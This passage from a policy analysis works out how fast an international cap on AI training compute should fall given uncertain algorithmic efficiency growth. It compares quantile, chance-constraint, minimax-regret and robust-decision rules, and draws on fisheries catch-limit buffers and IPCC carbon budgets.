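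The two versions of the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues show how much these rates depend on the uncertainty in efficiency growth. The calculation below applies linear costs with a harm ratio of 10 to the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months and the published version's pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

A log-normal curve, which is a normal curve fitted to the logarithm of the halving time, conveniently represents each interval. For the preprint, the curve has a centre of 8.4 months and a standard deviation of 0.263 in natural logarithms. A harm ratio of 10 means choosing a halving time with only a 1-in-11 chance that the true one is shorter. For this curve, that halving time is 5.9 months, so the cap should fall by a factor of 4.1 each year.

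The answer for the pooled interval depends on its confidence level, which Ho and colleagues describe inconsistently. If 1.7 to 22.5 months is a 95% interval, the same calculation gives 26× a year. If it is a 90% interval, which is more likely, the answer is 46×. Their abstract gives a rounded 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which lowers the answer to 28×. Rounding 1.7 months up to 2 therefore changes the answer almost as much as switching from a 90% to a 95% interval.

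The fit is also imperfect, because the curve is centred on 6.2 months while the pooled estimates have a median of 7.5 months. A curve that keeps the 7.5-month median and matches only the fast end of the 90% interval gives 40× a year, so the mismatch does not change the conclusion much.

| Distribution | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 5 to 14 months (95%) | 2.7× | 3.5× | 4.1× | 6.3× |
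| Pooled, 1.7 to 22.5 months (as a 95% interval) | 3.8× | 10× | 26× | 515× |
| Pooled, 1.7 to 22.5 months (as a 90% interval) | 3.8× | 14× | 46× | about 4,400× |
| Working distribution | 10× | 29× | 53× | 186× |

With the preprint's interval, increasing the harm ratio from 1 to 100 raises the rate from 2.7× to 6.3×. Keeping the ratio at 10 but switching to the pooled interval raises the rate from 4.1× to at least 26×. The choice between versions of the same paper can therefore change the schedule more than drafters' views on the value of the future.

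The safety margin is the number of standard deviations to add, which the harm ratio determines, multiplied by the size of one standard deviation, which the width of the interval determines. If either number is small, changing the other has little effect on the margin. Under the working distribution, halving the standard deviation changes the rate as much as lowering the harm ratio from 10 to about 3.

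An interval that is too narrow can therefore lead to a much worse schedule. If the working distribution is right and the harm ratio is 10, lowering the cap by a factor of 4.1 a year has an expected loss 4.8 times that of the best schedule. This is partly because the preprint's central estimate is lower, but its narrow interval also leaves almost no margin to compensate.

### Whether harm ratios are too arbitrary to use

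This calculation needs a single harm ratio, which may seem invented and make the result look falsely precise, because estimates of the stakes from the models of extinction risk and economic growth discussed earlier differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

However, any rate the parties choose implies a harm ratio, even if they never discuss one. Under the working distribution, a cap that halves every eight months has only a 16% chance of keeping up with efficiency. That schedule would be best only if falling too fast were more than five times as harmful as falling too slowly. Some critics of an agreement may believe this, but drafters who chose eight months because it was the usual estimate probably don't.

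The calculation is also robust to large errors in the ratio. The next table shows the expected cost of several schedules relative to the best one if the true ratio is 10 and costs are linear.

| Decline rate | Harm ratio at which it would be best | Expected cost if the true ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | 0.19 | 6.1 |
| 10× | 1 | 2.4 |
| 29× | 4 | 1.15 |
| 53× | 10 | 1 |
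| 186× | 100 | 1.32 |

Overestimating the ratio by a factor of ten raises the expected cost by about a third, while underestimating it by a factor of ten more than doubles the cost. Overestimating does more harm if the true ratio is 1, in which case assuming 10 makes the cost 1.8 times the minimum. Drafters therefore need only a rough ratio, and they have some reason to choose a higher one when in doubt. This may not hold if a fast schedule drives out a major power and the agreement collapses, because the cost of cutting too fast then jumps instead of rising linearly, and the table underestimates it.

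It may also be possible to infer a harm ratio from past decisions. Zellner shows how to estimate the linex parameter, c, from a forecaster's record by dividing twice the average error by the variance of the forecasts, with the appropriate sign. Suppose a technical body had set the decline rate for several years, exceeding true efficiency growth by an average of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. With the variance of the working distribution, 0.297, the estimate of c would be about 2, equivalent to a harm ratio of just under 4.

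Such an estimate would show how the body had behaved, not what the true costs were. Zellner warns that errors alone can't show whether forecasters were rationally cautious, irrational, or affected by something peculiar to the period. In his example, most forecasters in one study had underestimated inflation and overestimated economic growth, which fits all three explanations. No compute cap has a record to examine yet, so the method would be more useful at a later review, when governments could compare the caution they had shown with the caution they had intended.

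### Whether the fast end of the distribution is real

A second objection is that the fastest estimates may be statistical artefacts. Ho and colleagues doubt their own shortest halving times. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how such estimates arise, in which extending the fivefold, one-month gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 to a full year implies growth of 5^12, or about 244 million times. A schedule should not depend on figures like these.

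How much the best rate depends on the fastest cases varies with the loss function. Under linear costs, only the position of the quantile matters. At a harm ratio of 10, the best rate would be 53× whether the fastest 9% of cases were all 60× a year or all 244 million times a year. Linex costs and proportional harm give more weight to more extreme cases, so the best rate also depends on how extreme those cases are.

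One can test this by removing all cases above 100× a year, about 3% of the working distribution, and scaling up the rest.

| Rule | Full distribution | Without rates above 100× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear costs, harm ratio of 10 | 53× | 43× |
| Linear costs, harm ratio of 100 | 186× | 86× |
| Linex costs, harm ratio of 10 | 31× | 20× |
| Proportional harm, three years | 106× | 32× |

The recommendation for a harm ratio of 10 is fairly robust. The recommendations for a harm ratio of 100 and for proportional harm over three years depend on the most doubtful 3% of the distribution, so anyone who relies on them has to defend that 3%.

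The working distribution may also give too little probability to fast efficiency growth. It practically rules out growth of 100,000× in a year, which automated AI research might make possible. If there were a 5% chance of this, the best rate of decline at a harm ratio of 10 would rise from 53× to 86× a year. At a harm ratio of 100, the cap would have to match even the fastest case, falling 100,000× a year and reaching the floor in about five months. The choice of rate would then hardly matter, and the parties would need other ways to prevent dangerous training.

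At a harm ratio of 10, removing the most extreme rates lowers the recommendation to 43×, while adding a small chance of explosive progress raises it to 86×. Neither correction brings it near 10×, let alone the 2.8× of an eight-month schedule. To bring it that low, a critic would have to argue that the centre of the distribution is too high, not only that its fast end is an artefact.

### Stating an accepted probability of failure instead

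Governments may find it easier to agree that a cap should have no more than a 10% chance of falling behind efficiency growth than to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Mathematicians call such a rule a chance constraint. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) defines it as a requirement that a condition hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the accepted probability of failure. For a compute cap, the condition is that the decline rate is at least as high as the true rate of efficiency growth.

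Climate policy offers a precedent. *Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty*, by Held, Kriegler and colleagues, looks for the energy investments that maximize social welfare while keeping global warming below a limit with a chosen probability. This approach does not require putting a price on exceeding the limit.

For a compute cap, this rule chooses a quantile, just as linear costs do. An accepted failure probability of ε corresponds to a harm ratio of (1 − ε) ÷ ε:

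| Accepted chance of falling behind | Equivalent harm ratio | Decline rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 29× |
| 10% | 9 | 50× |
| 5% | 19 | 79× |
| 1% | 99 | 185× |

A government that insists on 5% is therefore acting as if a loose cap were 19 times as harmful as a tight one. 5% may be easier to negotiate because it is familiar, but that doesn't make it the right number here. Governments would be sensible to calculate the ratio their chosen percentage implies before signing, and to ask whether anyone would defend it.

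The parties also have to define failure. The table counts even slightly positive drift as failure, though it might do no harm for decades. The parties could instead limit the probability that the cap permits a dangerous model during the life of the agreement. A starting buffer would then allow a slower decline. This definition is closer to what they care about, but it requires an estimate of where the danger level is, which nobody has.

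A chance constraint also ignores the size of a failure, so it treats a cap that ends up 2× too loose like one that ends up 10,000× too loose. Financial regulators face the same problem with "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio will stay below with a given probability. One remedy is to limit "conditional value at risk", the average size of the worst losses. But Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, points out that no scoring method rewards forecasters for reporting this measure honestly, whereas such methods exist for quantiles. Quantiles therefore have an advantage for a treaty body that has to judge competing forecasts from governments that do not trust each other.

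Gneiting mainly argues that anyone who asks for a forecast should specify either the loss function or the exact quantity they want, such as a mean or a quantile. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the prices, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error because the informed forecaster reported the mean, and the median minimizes expected absolute error.

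The same confusion could easily affect a compute cap. A technical body asked for its "best estimate" of the annual efficiency factor could honestly answer 2×, 10× or 22×, which are the most likely value, median and mean of the working distribution. None of these is the right rate for a harm ratio of 10. The agreement should instead call for an estimate of the rate that efficiency growth has a 91% chance of staying below, and the parties should score the answers with the same harm ratio they used to choose that percentage.

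## Choosing a rate when no probability distribution can be trusted

The working distribution is one researcher's best guess, so a government that dislikes the resulting decline rate could reasonably reject the distribution. Decision theorists have developed several ways to choose without agreed probabilities, but these still depend on judgments about which rates are credible and how harmful each error would be.

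### Risk and deep uncertainty

A large car insurer does not know which customers will crash this year, but it can predict fairly well how many will. Economists call this risk. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, contrasts it with uncertainty, in which people must also estimate the process that produces the outcomes. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define a further category, deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the right probabilities or the value of the possible outcomes.

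A falling compute cap involves all three kinds of disagreement. Most of the specifications that Ho and colleagues compared predict about equally well, so we cannot tell from the data which model is right.

The probabilities are also open to dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* opens with three estimates that nearly agree: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues' figure of about 3× a year, derived from the prices of open models. A delegation that wanted a slow schedule could cite all three, and one that wanted a fast schedule could cite Scher's median of 16× a year for catch-up progress or METR's evidence that progress has since accelerated, without either making an obvious mistake. More data would help, but no developer has worked under a falling cap, so past data cannot show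 which method best predicts progress under one.

As for the value of the outcomes, plausible assumptions gave harm ratios from about 0.5 to 120.

### Planning for the fastest credible rate

The simplest response is to lower the cap at the fastest rate of efficiency growth that anyone can credibly defend. The pooled interval from Ho and colleagues has a halving time of 1.7 months at its fast end. At that rate, the cap would fall by a factor of 133 each year and reach 10^22 FLOP in just over 11 months.

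This worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but someone still has to decide which estimates are credible.

| Fastest rate accepted as credible | Source of the figure | Months from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 13.5 |
| 133× | Pooled interval, at 90% | 11.3 |
| 200× | Top of Scher's forecast | 10.4 |
| 400× | Top of the direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9.2 |
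| 10,300× | Pooled interval, at 95% | 6.0 |

The rule also leaves out the harm of cutting too fast. If the cap fell 133× a year while efficiency grew only 3× a year, the effective cap would be about 36 times tighter than intended by the time the legal cap reached 10^22 FLOP. A party that already doubted the fast estimates would have little reason to stay in the agreement.

### Minimizing the largest regret

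Another rule takes both errors into account. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed judging a choice by its regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight. In the notation of Lempert and colleagues, the regret of strategy j in future f is

regret(j, f) = performance of the best strategy in f − performance of j in f

The minimax regret rule selects the strategy with the smallest maximum regret across all the futures. For a compute cap, the best schedule in hindsight falls exactly as fast as efficiency grows. Under linear losses, that schedule has zero loss, so the regret of any other schedule equals its loss from drift.

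The table applies the rule to three possible growth rates and the three schedules that match them. One unit of regret is the harm from a cap that falls too fast by one order of magnitude per year.

| Harm ratio | Schedule | Regret if efficiency grows 3× | Regret if it grows 10× | Regret if it grows 50× | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 0 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 10× | 0.52 | 0 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
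| 1 | 50× | 1.22 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 3× | 0 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 10× | 0.52 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50× | 1.22 | 0.70 | 0 | **1.22** |

The rule selects the 10× schedule at a harm ratio of 1 and the 50× schedule at a ratio of 10. It switches at a ratio of about 1.75, so drafters who think a loose cap is at least twice as harmful as a tight one should choose 50×, the fastest of the three schedules.

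If the parties can choose any rate, the best one balances the regret at the two ends of the range. With a slowest credible rate L and a fastest credible rate H, both in orders of magnitude a year, and a harm ratio r:

d = (r × H + L) ÷ (r + 1)

For a range of 3× to 50× a year, minimax regret gives a rate of 12× at a harm ratio of 1 and 39× at a ratio of 10. The quantile rule would give the same rates if every rate in the range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Using minimax regret therefore still amounts to choosing a distribution, in this case a flat one on that scale.

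The answer also depends entirely on the two ends of the range. If the parties accept 400× instead of 50× as the fastest credible rate, the best decline rate at a harm ratio of 10 rises from 39× to 256× a year. Lempert and colleagues note that Savage himself described this fault, that the rule can give too much weight to unlikely extremes. It also ignores how many people hold each view, and participants can manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs. In a treaty negotiation, one delegation could multiply the decline rate more than sixfold by insisting that 400× is credible.

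Savage recommended the rule for groups that are vague about probabilities but sure that some option's worst possible loss is acceptably small. A compute cap probably does not meet the second condition. If efficiency grew 3× a year, the 256× schedule would tighten the cap about 85 times more than necessary each year, which might be enough to break up the agreement.

### Looking for a schedule that works tolerably under every model

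Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at RAND, partly to avoid these faults. Analysts generate hundreds to millions of possible futures by computer and look for a strategy that performs reasonably well across them compared with the alternatives. They then search for futures in which that strategy fails, and revise it. They judge performance by several sets of values, because the parties may want different things.

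Lempert and colleagues' method treats extreme cases differently from minimax regret. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, but if a recommendation depends on one strange future, people can examine that future and discard it. They also suggest testing a strategy against many probability distributions when nobody can defend a single one.

The next table shows a small version of this test, using the estimates already discussed. It compares five schedules under four distributions, with linear costs and a harm ratio of 10. Each figure is the schedule's expected cost minus that of the best possible schedule under the same distribution, in the same units as before. Scher's forecast is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

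| Schedule | Preprint interval | Pooled interval (90%) | Working distribution | Scher's forecast | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 0.2 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 10× | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 30× | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50× | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | **1.0** |
| 133× | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The 50× schedule has the smallest maximum, and the maximums for 30× and 133× are not much larger. The parties can therefore agree on a rate in this range without agreeing on a distribution. The eight-month schedule works well only if the preprint's narrow interval is right.

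The parties do have to agree roughly on the harm ratio. At a ratio of 1, the eight-month schedule has the smallest maximum regret of the five (about 0.3), followed by 10× a year (about 0.5), while 50× a year reaches 1.2. If some parties believe the ratio is 1 and others believe it is 10, 50× a year is still the safest compromise, because its regret never exceeds 1.2 for either group. But the parties who believe the ratio is 1 would be accepting a schedule they consider much too fast.

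Lempert and colleagues tried their method on global sustainable development and found that no fixed strategy was robust. Strategies that could change as new information arrived did better. A fixed 50× schedule has a similar weakness, because it lowers the cap to 10^22 FLOP within 14 months even if efficiency grows only 3× a year, with no provision for correcting the rate.

### When the expected loss has no limit

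Weitzman raises the more basic problem that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite, in which case comparing expected losses gives no answer. His argument is about climate change, but it applies more generally.

1. Suppose growth in future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Severe disasters then become rare faster than they become worse, and the expected loss is finite.
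2. In practice, people must estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and it could be larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are much less rare.
3. The probability of a disaster now falls only as a power of its size. The value of an extra unit of consumption, which measures how badly people need it, rises exponentially.
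4. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite.

More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

Two of the earlier loss functions for a compute cap, linex costs and proportional harm, also grow exponentially with drift. If efficiency growth had the tails of a Student-t distribution, the expected cost under either function would be infinite for every schedule, so the theorem would give no reason to prefer a fast schedule to a slow one. With linear costs, the expected cost is finite as long as average efficiency growth is finite, so the quantile rule still gives an answer.

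The economist William Nordhaus disputes how often the theorem applies. His 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that the tails must be fat relative to people's aversion to risk. He tests this with economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and finds that the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

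Nordhaus also objects to treating the loss as unlimited. Under the usual utility function, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, which suggests that the loss should have a ceiling. Nordhaus also uses ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, but efficiency growth has no comparable ceiling, at least over a year or two.

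*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. In the same journal symposium, Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on extreme risks, although the weight given to the future still mattered under some plausible assumptions. The infinite result may therefore be a mathematical curiosity, but welfare estimates are still sensitive to extreme risks.

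A ceiling on the loss makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the ceiling. Weitzman gives an example in which society faces a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption, it should give up about 83% of consumption to remove the risk. If it values survival at 100 times its consumption, the same formula gives 33%.

The same thing happens with a compute cap. Suppose the loss is fixed if the cap falls more slowly than efficiency grows, however small the gap, and each order of magnitude added to the annual decline rate causes one unit of loss. The table shows the best schedule for three sizes of the fixed loss. The thin-tailed case uses the working distribution. The fat-tailed case has the same 10% chance of growth above 50× a year, but beyond that point the probability of exceeding a given growth rate falls only eightfold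 each time the number of orders of magnitude in that rate doubles.

| Loss from falling behind | Best rate, thin tail | Best rate, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 122× | 91× |
| 100 units | 395× | about 3,000× |
| 1,000 units | 954× | about 1.6 million× |

Making the loss 100 times as large multiplies the best annual rate by about 8 if the distribution has a thin tail, and by about 17,000 if it has a fat one. Nobody has enough data to tell the two apart, so beyond a certain point the calculation mostly reflects its assumptions.

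### Where a faster rate stops helping

The difference between these rates matters much less than it seems, because both caps reach the floor of 10^22 FLOP within months and then stop falling. A cap that falls 3,000× a year gets there in seven months, and one that falls 1.6 million× a year gets there in four.

Suppose efficiency grows 133× a year, and a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP at the start. The model becomes possible when the legal cap permits it or when its compute requirement reaches the floor, whichever comes first.

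| Schedule | When the dangerous model becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 14 months |
| 10× a year | 21 months |
| 50× a year | 23 months |
| 133× a year | 23 months |
| 10^22 FLOP from the first day | 23 months |

The worst-case rule would choose the 133× schedule for exactly this situation, yet it gains nothing over the 50× schedule. Let B be the starting buffer and R the distance from the first cap to the floor, both in orders of magnitude, and let g be true efficiency growth. The model's compute requirement reaches the floor after (B + R) ÷ g years. A schedule with decline rate d permits the model before then only if

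d < g × R ÷ (B + R)

Here B and R are both 2, so the cap only has to fall half as fast as efficiency grows, measured in orders of magnitude. A 50× schedule would be fast enough if efficiency grew by no more than 2,500× a year. That limit would drop to about 350× a year with a buffer of one order of magnitude, and to 50× with no buffer.

The formula assumes that the floor is a sharp limit and that the parties know the size of the buffer. They don't know its size, and it could be much smaller than they think, or already gone. A faster schedule also helps more if hidden clusters are a poor substitute for legal training. But once the range of credible growth rates extends into the hundreds or thousands, the decline rate is no longer the most important choice.

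The parties could instead set a very low cap from the first day. If a dangerous model needs only 10^23 FLOP at the start, a first cap of 10^24 permits it immediately, however fast the cap falls afterward. Starting at 10^22 would delay it by about six months if efficiency grows 133× a year, or by a year at 10×. But the parties would immediately lose all the useful models that need between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

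The other alternative is to slow efficiency growth, for example with the research restrictions in the MIRI draft. This is the only option here that moves the 23-month date without lowering the floor. If restrictions cut growth from 133× to about 12× a year (half as many orders of magnitude), the date would move from 23 months to 45, which no decline rate could achieve.

Nordhaus uses the example of asteroids to argue that if no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice of policy. Algorithmic efficiency growth of 100,000× a year is a strong argument for restricting research while that is still possible, but a weak argument for changing a 50× schedule to a 5,000× one.

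### Whether this kind of precaution can justify anything

If a small, poorly understood chance of catastrophe is enough to justify drastic action, it could justify banning almost any new technology. Weitzman asks whether the theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". The same reasoning could also justify opposite policies. One government might fear that a loose cap leads to extinction, and another that a tight cap prevents the discovery of a defence against some future pandemic. Neither can show that the outcome the other fears has zero probability.

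Weitzman answers by comparing what people know about each danger. For genetically modified crops, countless mutations have already undergone natural selection, which gives some reason to think that modified plants will not overrun wild ones. For asteroids, astronomers know roughly how often large ones strike. Weitzman crudely estimates that extreme warming over two centuries is about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact. Climate change has neither a reassuring mechanism nor a long record of similar events, so it deserves more caution than the other two. This comparison is partly intuitive, as Weitzman admits, but it shows that the argument need not apply equally to every imaginable disaster.

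A compute cap passes the same test up to a point. Several studies have found efficiency growth of 16× a year or more, and Ho's interval implies about a 10% chance of more than 50×. The survey median of 5% or 10% for existential risk from AI is also far higher than the risk from asteroids, although it covers advanced AI in general. These reasons to insure against fast growth do not depend on infinite losses. The evidence for growth of thousands of times a year is much weaker and comes mainly from speculation about automated research.

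The measures Barnett proposes for today, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, are relatively cheap. A rapidly falling cap costs more and could drive countries out of the agreement, so justifying it requires better evidence than justifying a chip registry.

The best reply to the objection is therefore to require that each extra step of caution reduce the chance of the feared outcome by enough to justify the risks that step adds. Moving from an eight-month schedule to a fall of about 50× a year can meet that requirement if the harm ratio is around 10. Moving from 50× to several thousand× a year usually cannot, because the cap soon reaches the floor at either rate.

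## How fisheries, carbon budgets and emissions caps set their margins

Regulators of fish catches and greenhouse gases have also had to set numerical limits based on uncertain science, and some of their margins have a track record of more than ten years. The rule that US fisheries managers use is the closest match to a falling compute cap, because it derives the margin from a stated probability of failure.

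### Catch limits and the accepted chance of overfishing

A 2006 revision of the main US fisheries law requires annual catch limits, and federal guidelines tell the regional councils that set them to allow for scientific uncertainty. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which covers the West Coast, starts from the "overfishing limit". This is the catch that results from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield. Nobody knows its true value, so the council sets the allowed catch somewhat below the estimate:

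allowed catch = estimated overfishing limit × e^(z × σ)

Here σ is the uncertainty of the estimate, measured as the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. P* is the accepted probability that the allowed catch exceeds the true overfishing limit, and z is the standard normal quantile for P*. For a P* of 0.45, z is −0.126. If σ is 0.36, the multiplier is e^(−0.045), or 0.956, so the allowed catch is 4.4% below the estimate. With the same σ, a P* of 0.40 gives a cut of 8.7%.

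The P* method is a case of the quantile rule, with a harm ratio of (1 − P*) ÷ P*. The council's maximum P* is 0.45, which implies that overfishing is only about 1.2 times as harmful as fishing too little. That ratio may be reasonable for one year's catch of a stock that can recover, but it would be hard to defend for a dangerous AI model, which nobody can reliably delete.

The division of labour carries over better to a compute agreement. Scientists choose σ, a technical question, and the council chooses P*, a policy question. A technical body could likewise estimate the spread of efficiency growth while governments negotiate the acceptable chance of falling behind.

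### Measuring uncertainty by comparing successive estimates

Each assessment of a fish stock comes with a margin of error, but these margins are often too narrow. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) therefore compared successive estimates of the same stock in the same past years, using 81 assessments of 17 stocks. Fifteen of the assessments covered Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied species, and their estimates of its spawning biomass in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

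They calculated σ as

σ = √(Σ(ln B − mean of ln B)² ÷ Σ(n − 1))

B is one assessment's estimate of the biomass in a given year, and n is the number of assessments that cover that year. The mean is over those n assessments. The first sum runs over all the estimates and the second over all the years.

The result was 0.36, or a typical deviation of 37%. The assessments' own statistical errors averaged only 18%, because they are calculated with the model and many of its assumptions held fixed. The shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had one of the smallest reported errors (9%), but its assessments disagreed the most. Much of that disagreement came from new information about which fish the gear catches.

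Ralston and colleagues described 0.36 as a lower bound because it left out errors in forecasts and in the estimated sustainable fishing rate. The council doubled it for stocks with less data and quadrupled it for stocks with very little, choosing these multiples by judgment rather than measurement.

Later work supported a higher value. *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (Privitera-Johnson and Punt, 2019) notes that the original method compared estimates of past biomass, but managers need to know the future overfishing limit. Repeating the old method with newer assessments gave 0.389. Comparing projected overfishing limits gave 0.485 or 0.533, depending on the treatment of variation in the number of young fish.

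In its *Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), the council's scientific committee recommended a σ of 0.50, increased by 7.5% of that value for each further year since the last assessment. At a P* of 0.45, this raised the cut for a data-rich stock from 4.4% to 6.1% in the first year, and to 10% by the tenth. The council adopted the new values for catch limits from 2021.

The same comparison is possible for algorithmic efficiency, though with far fewer estimates. Five of the studies discussed earlier have central estimates of 2.23×, 3×, 3×, 6× and 16× a year. Applying the formula to their natural logarithms gives a σ of 0.79 for one year of efficiency growth, more than twice the original fisheries value. This is probably a lower bound, because the studies share data and none covers developers working under a cap. The working distribution, which is based on Ho's wider interval,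 has a σ of 1.25.

### Whether the buffers prevented overfishing

*Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025), by staff of the council and the National Marine Fisheries Service, reports that West Coast boats exceeded an annual catch limit only six times between 2011 and 2024, out of about 570 limits the council set. But in every one of those years, boats caught less than half the limit for most stocks, so they had little chance of exceeding most of the limits. Staying under a limit also doesn't show that the limit was safe.

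Recent revisions have been much larger than the buffers. The council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) puts the overfishing limit for sablefish at 14,935 tonnes in 2027, down from 39,085 in 2025. The 2025 buffer was 6.5%. Part of the 62% drop may be a real decline in the stock, but if even a quarter of the drop corrects an earlier overestimate, the buffer was too small.

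New England offers a clearer test. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019), in *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?*, examined nine stocks from 2004 to 2012. Managers there generally aimed for at most 75% of the fishing rate that defines overfishing, rather than using P*. This was a larger margin than the West Coast's, yet the target catch exceeded the overfishing limit implied by later assessments 94% of the time, and was more than twice that limit 71% of the time.

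Targets were too high mainly because assessments overestimated how many fish there were. The P* formula assumes that the true value is equally likely to be above or below the estimate, so it allows for random error but not for estimates that are consistently wrong in the same direction. Wiedenmann and Jensen tested a stricter rule, with a P* of 0.40 or lower and a much larger assumed uncertainty. It cut the typical target by only 26%, although the average target was more than five times too high.

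Combining several changes worked better: scaling down each new abundance estimate according to past overestimates, no longer relying on projected growth between assessments, and fishing depleted stocks less. Together these brought the average target down to a little over half the limit, except for one haddock stock in the last three years.

Such bias may not be typical. A 2022 comparison of stock assessments from several regions found little evidence of bias between successive assessments, although their spread varied by region (summarised in the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments*).

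For compute, a consistent error is a serious possibility. Most estimates of efficiency growth published since 2024 are higher than the original 3× a year. If that partly reflects past underestimation, drafters should first raise the central estimate rather than widen the margin around 3×.

The council's buffers have also come under political pressure. Catch limits for canary rockfish fell by 58% between 2020 and 2025, and those for shortspine thornyhead by 68%, partly because of new assessments and partly because of the larger σ. Industry advisers said the fishery was in crisis. One option in the staff report is to raise the maximum P* to 0.499, which would reduce the first-year buffer for a data-rich stock from 6.1% to about 0.1%. The maximum was still 0.45 in April 2026. Governments unhappy with a compute schedule could ask for a similar change, which would sound minor but remove nearly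 the whole margin.

### The fisheries formula applied to a compute cap

The equivalent of the overfishing limit for compute is the cap that would exactly offset efficiency growth. If the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency grows at the central rate of 10× a year, the offsetting cap after one year is 10^23 FLOP. The table shows how far below the central estimate the formula would set each limit.

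| Limit | σ | Cut at P* = 0.45 | Cut at P* = 0.40 | Cut at P* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich fish stock, 2011 value | 0.36 | 4.4% | 8.7% | 37% |
| Data-rich fish stock, 2019 value | 0.50 | 6.1% | 12% | 47% |
| Data-poor fish stock, 2019 value | 2.00 | 22% | 40% | 92% |
| Compute cap after one year, spread between five studies | 0.79 | 9.5% | 18% | 64% |
| Compute cap after one year, working distribution | 1.25 | 15% | 27% | 80% |
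| Compute cap after two years, working distribution | 2.51 | 27% | 47% | 96% |

At a P* of 0.45, the first-year buffer under the working distribution is more than three times the original fisheries buffer. It is still small, because it means lowering the cap 11.7× a year instead of 10×. The buffer becomes large only if governments also insist on a much lower chance of failure, such as the 10% that led to a 50× schedule earlier.

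Uncertainty also grows faster for compute, because an error in the growth rate compounds. The σ for a compute cap doubles in the second year, whereas the council's σ takes more than 13 years to double after an assessment. After about 19 months, the right level for the cap is as uncertain as the overfishing limit of a data-poor fish stock.

The choice of central estimate can matter more than the buffer. The five studies have a geometric mean of 4.5× a year. Using 10× instead lowers the first-year cap by 55%, more than any first-year buffer does at a P* of 0.40 or 0.45.

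### Carbon budgets for different levels of confidence

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a given level. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published budgets for 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2020, for several probabilities of success. The table pairs three of these budgets with compute caps that start at 10^24 FLOP. Under the working distribution, each cap has the same chance of keeping up with efficiency as its paired budget has of meeting the 1.5°C limit.

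| Chance of success | Carbon budget (billion tonnes) | Cut from the 50% budget | Compute cap after one year (FLOP) | Cut from the 50% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | – | 1.0 × 10^23 | – |
| 67% | 400 | 20% | 5.8 × 10^22 | 42% |
| 83% | 300 | 40% | 3.0 × 10^22 | 70% |

Reducing the chance of failure from one in two to about one in six requires cutting the carbon budget by 40% but the compute cap by 70%, because the spread is wider for compute. The three carbon budgets imply a σ of about 0.5, the same as for a data-rich fish stock.

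This format would suit a treaty negotiation, because governments could see how much lower the cap must be for each higher level of confidence before they choose one. But the percentages can make the budgets look more certain than they are, because they mainly reflect uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The IPCC warned that larger or smaller cuts in other greenhouse gases could change the budgets by 220 billion tonnes or more, which exceeds the gap between the 50% and 83% budgets. The published intervals for efficiency growth have a similar problem, since most leave out much of the gain from post-training.

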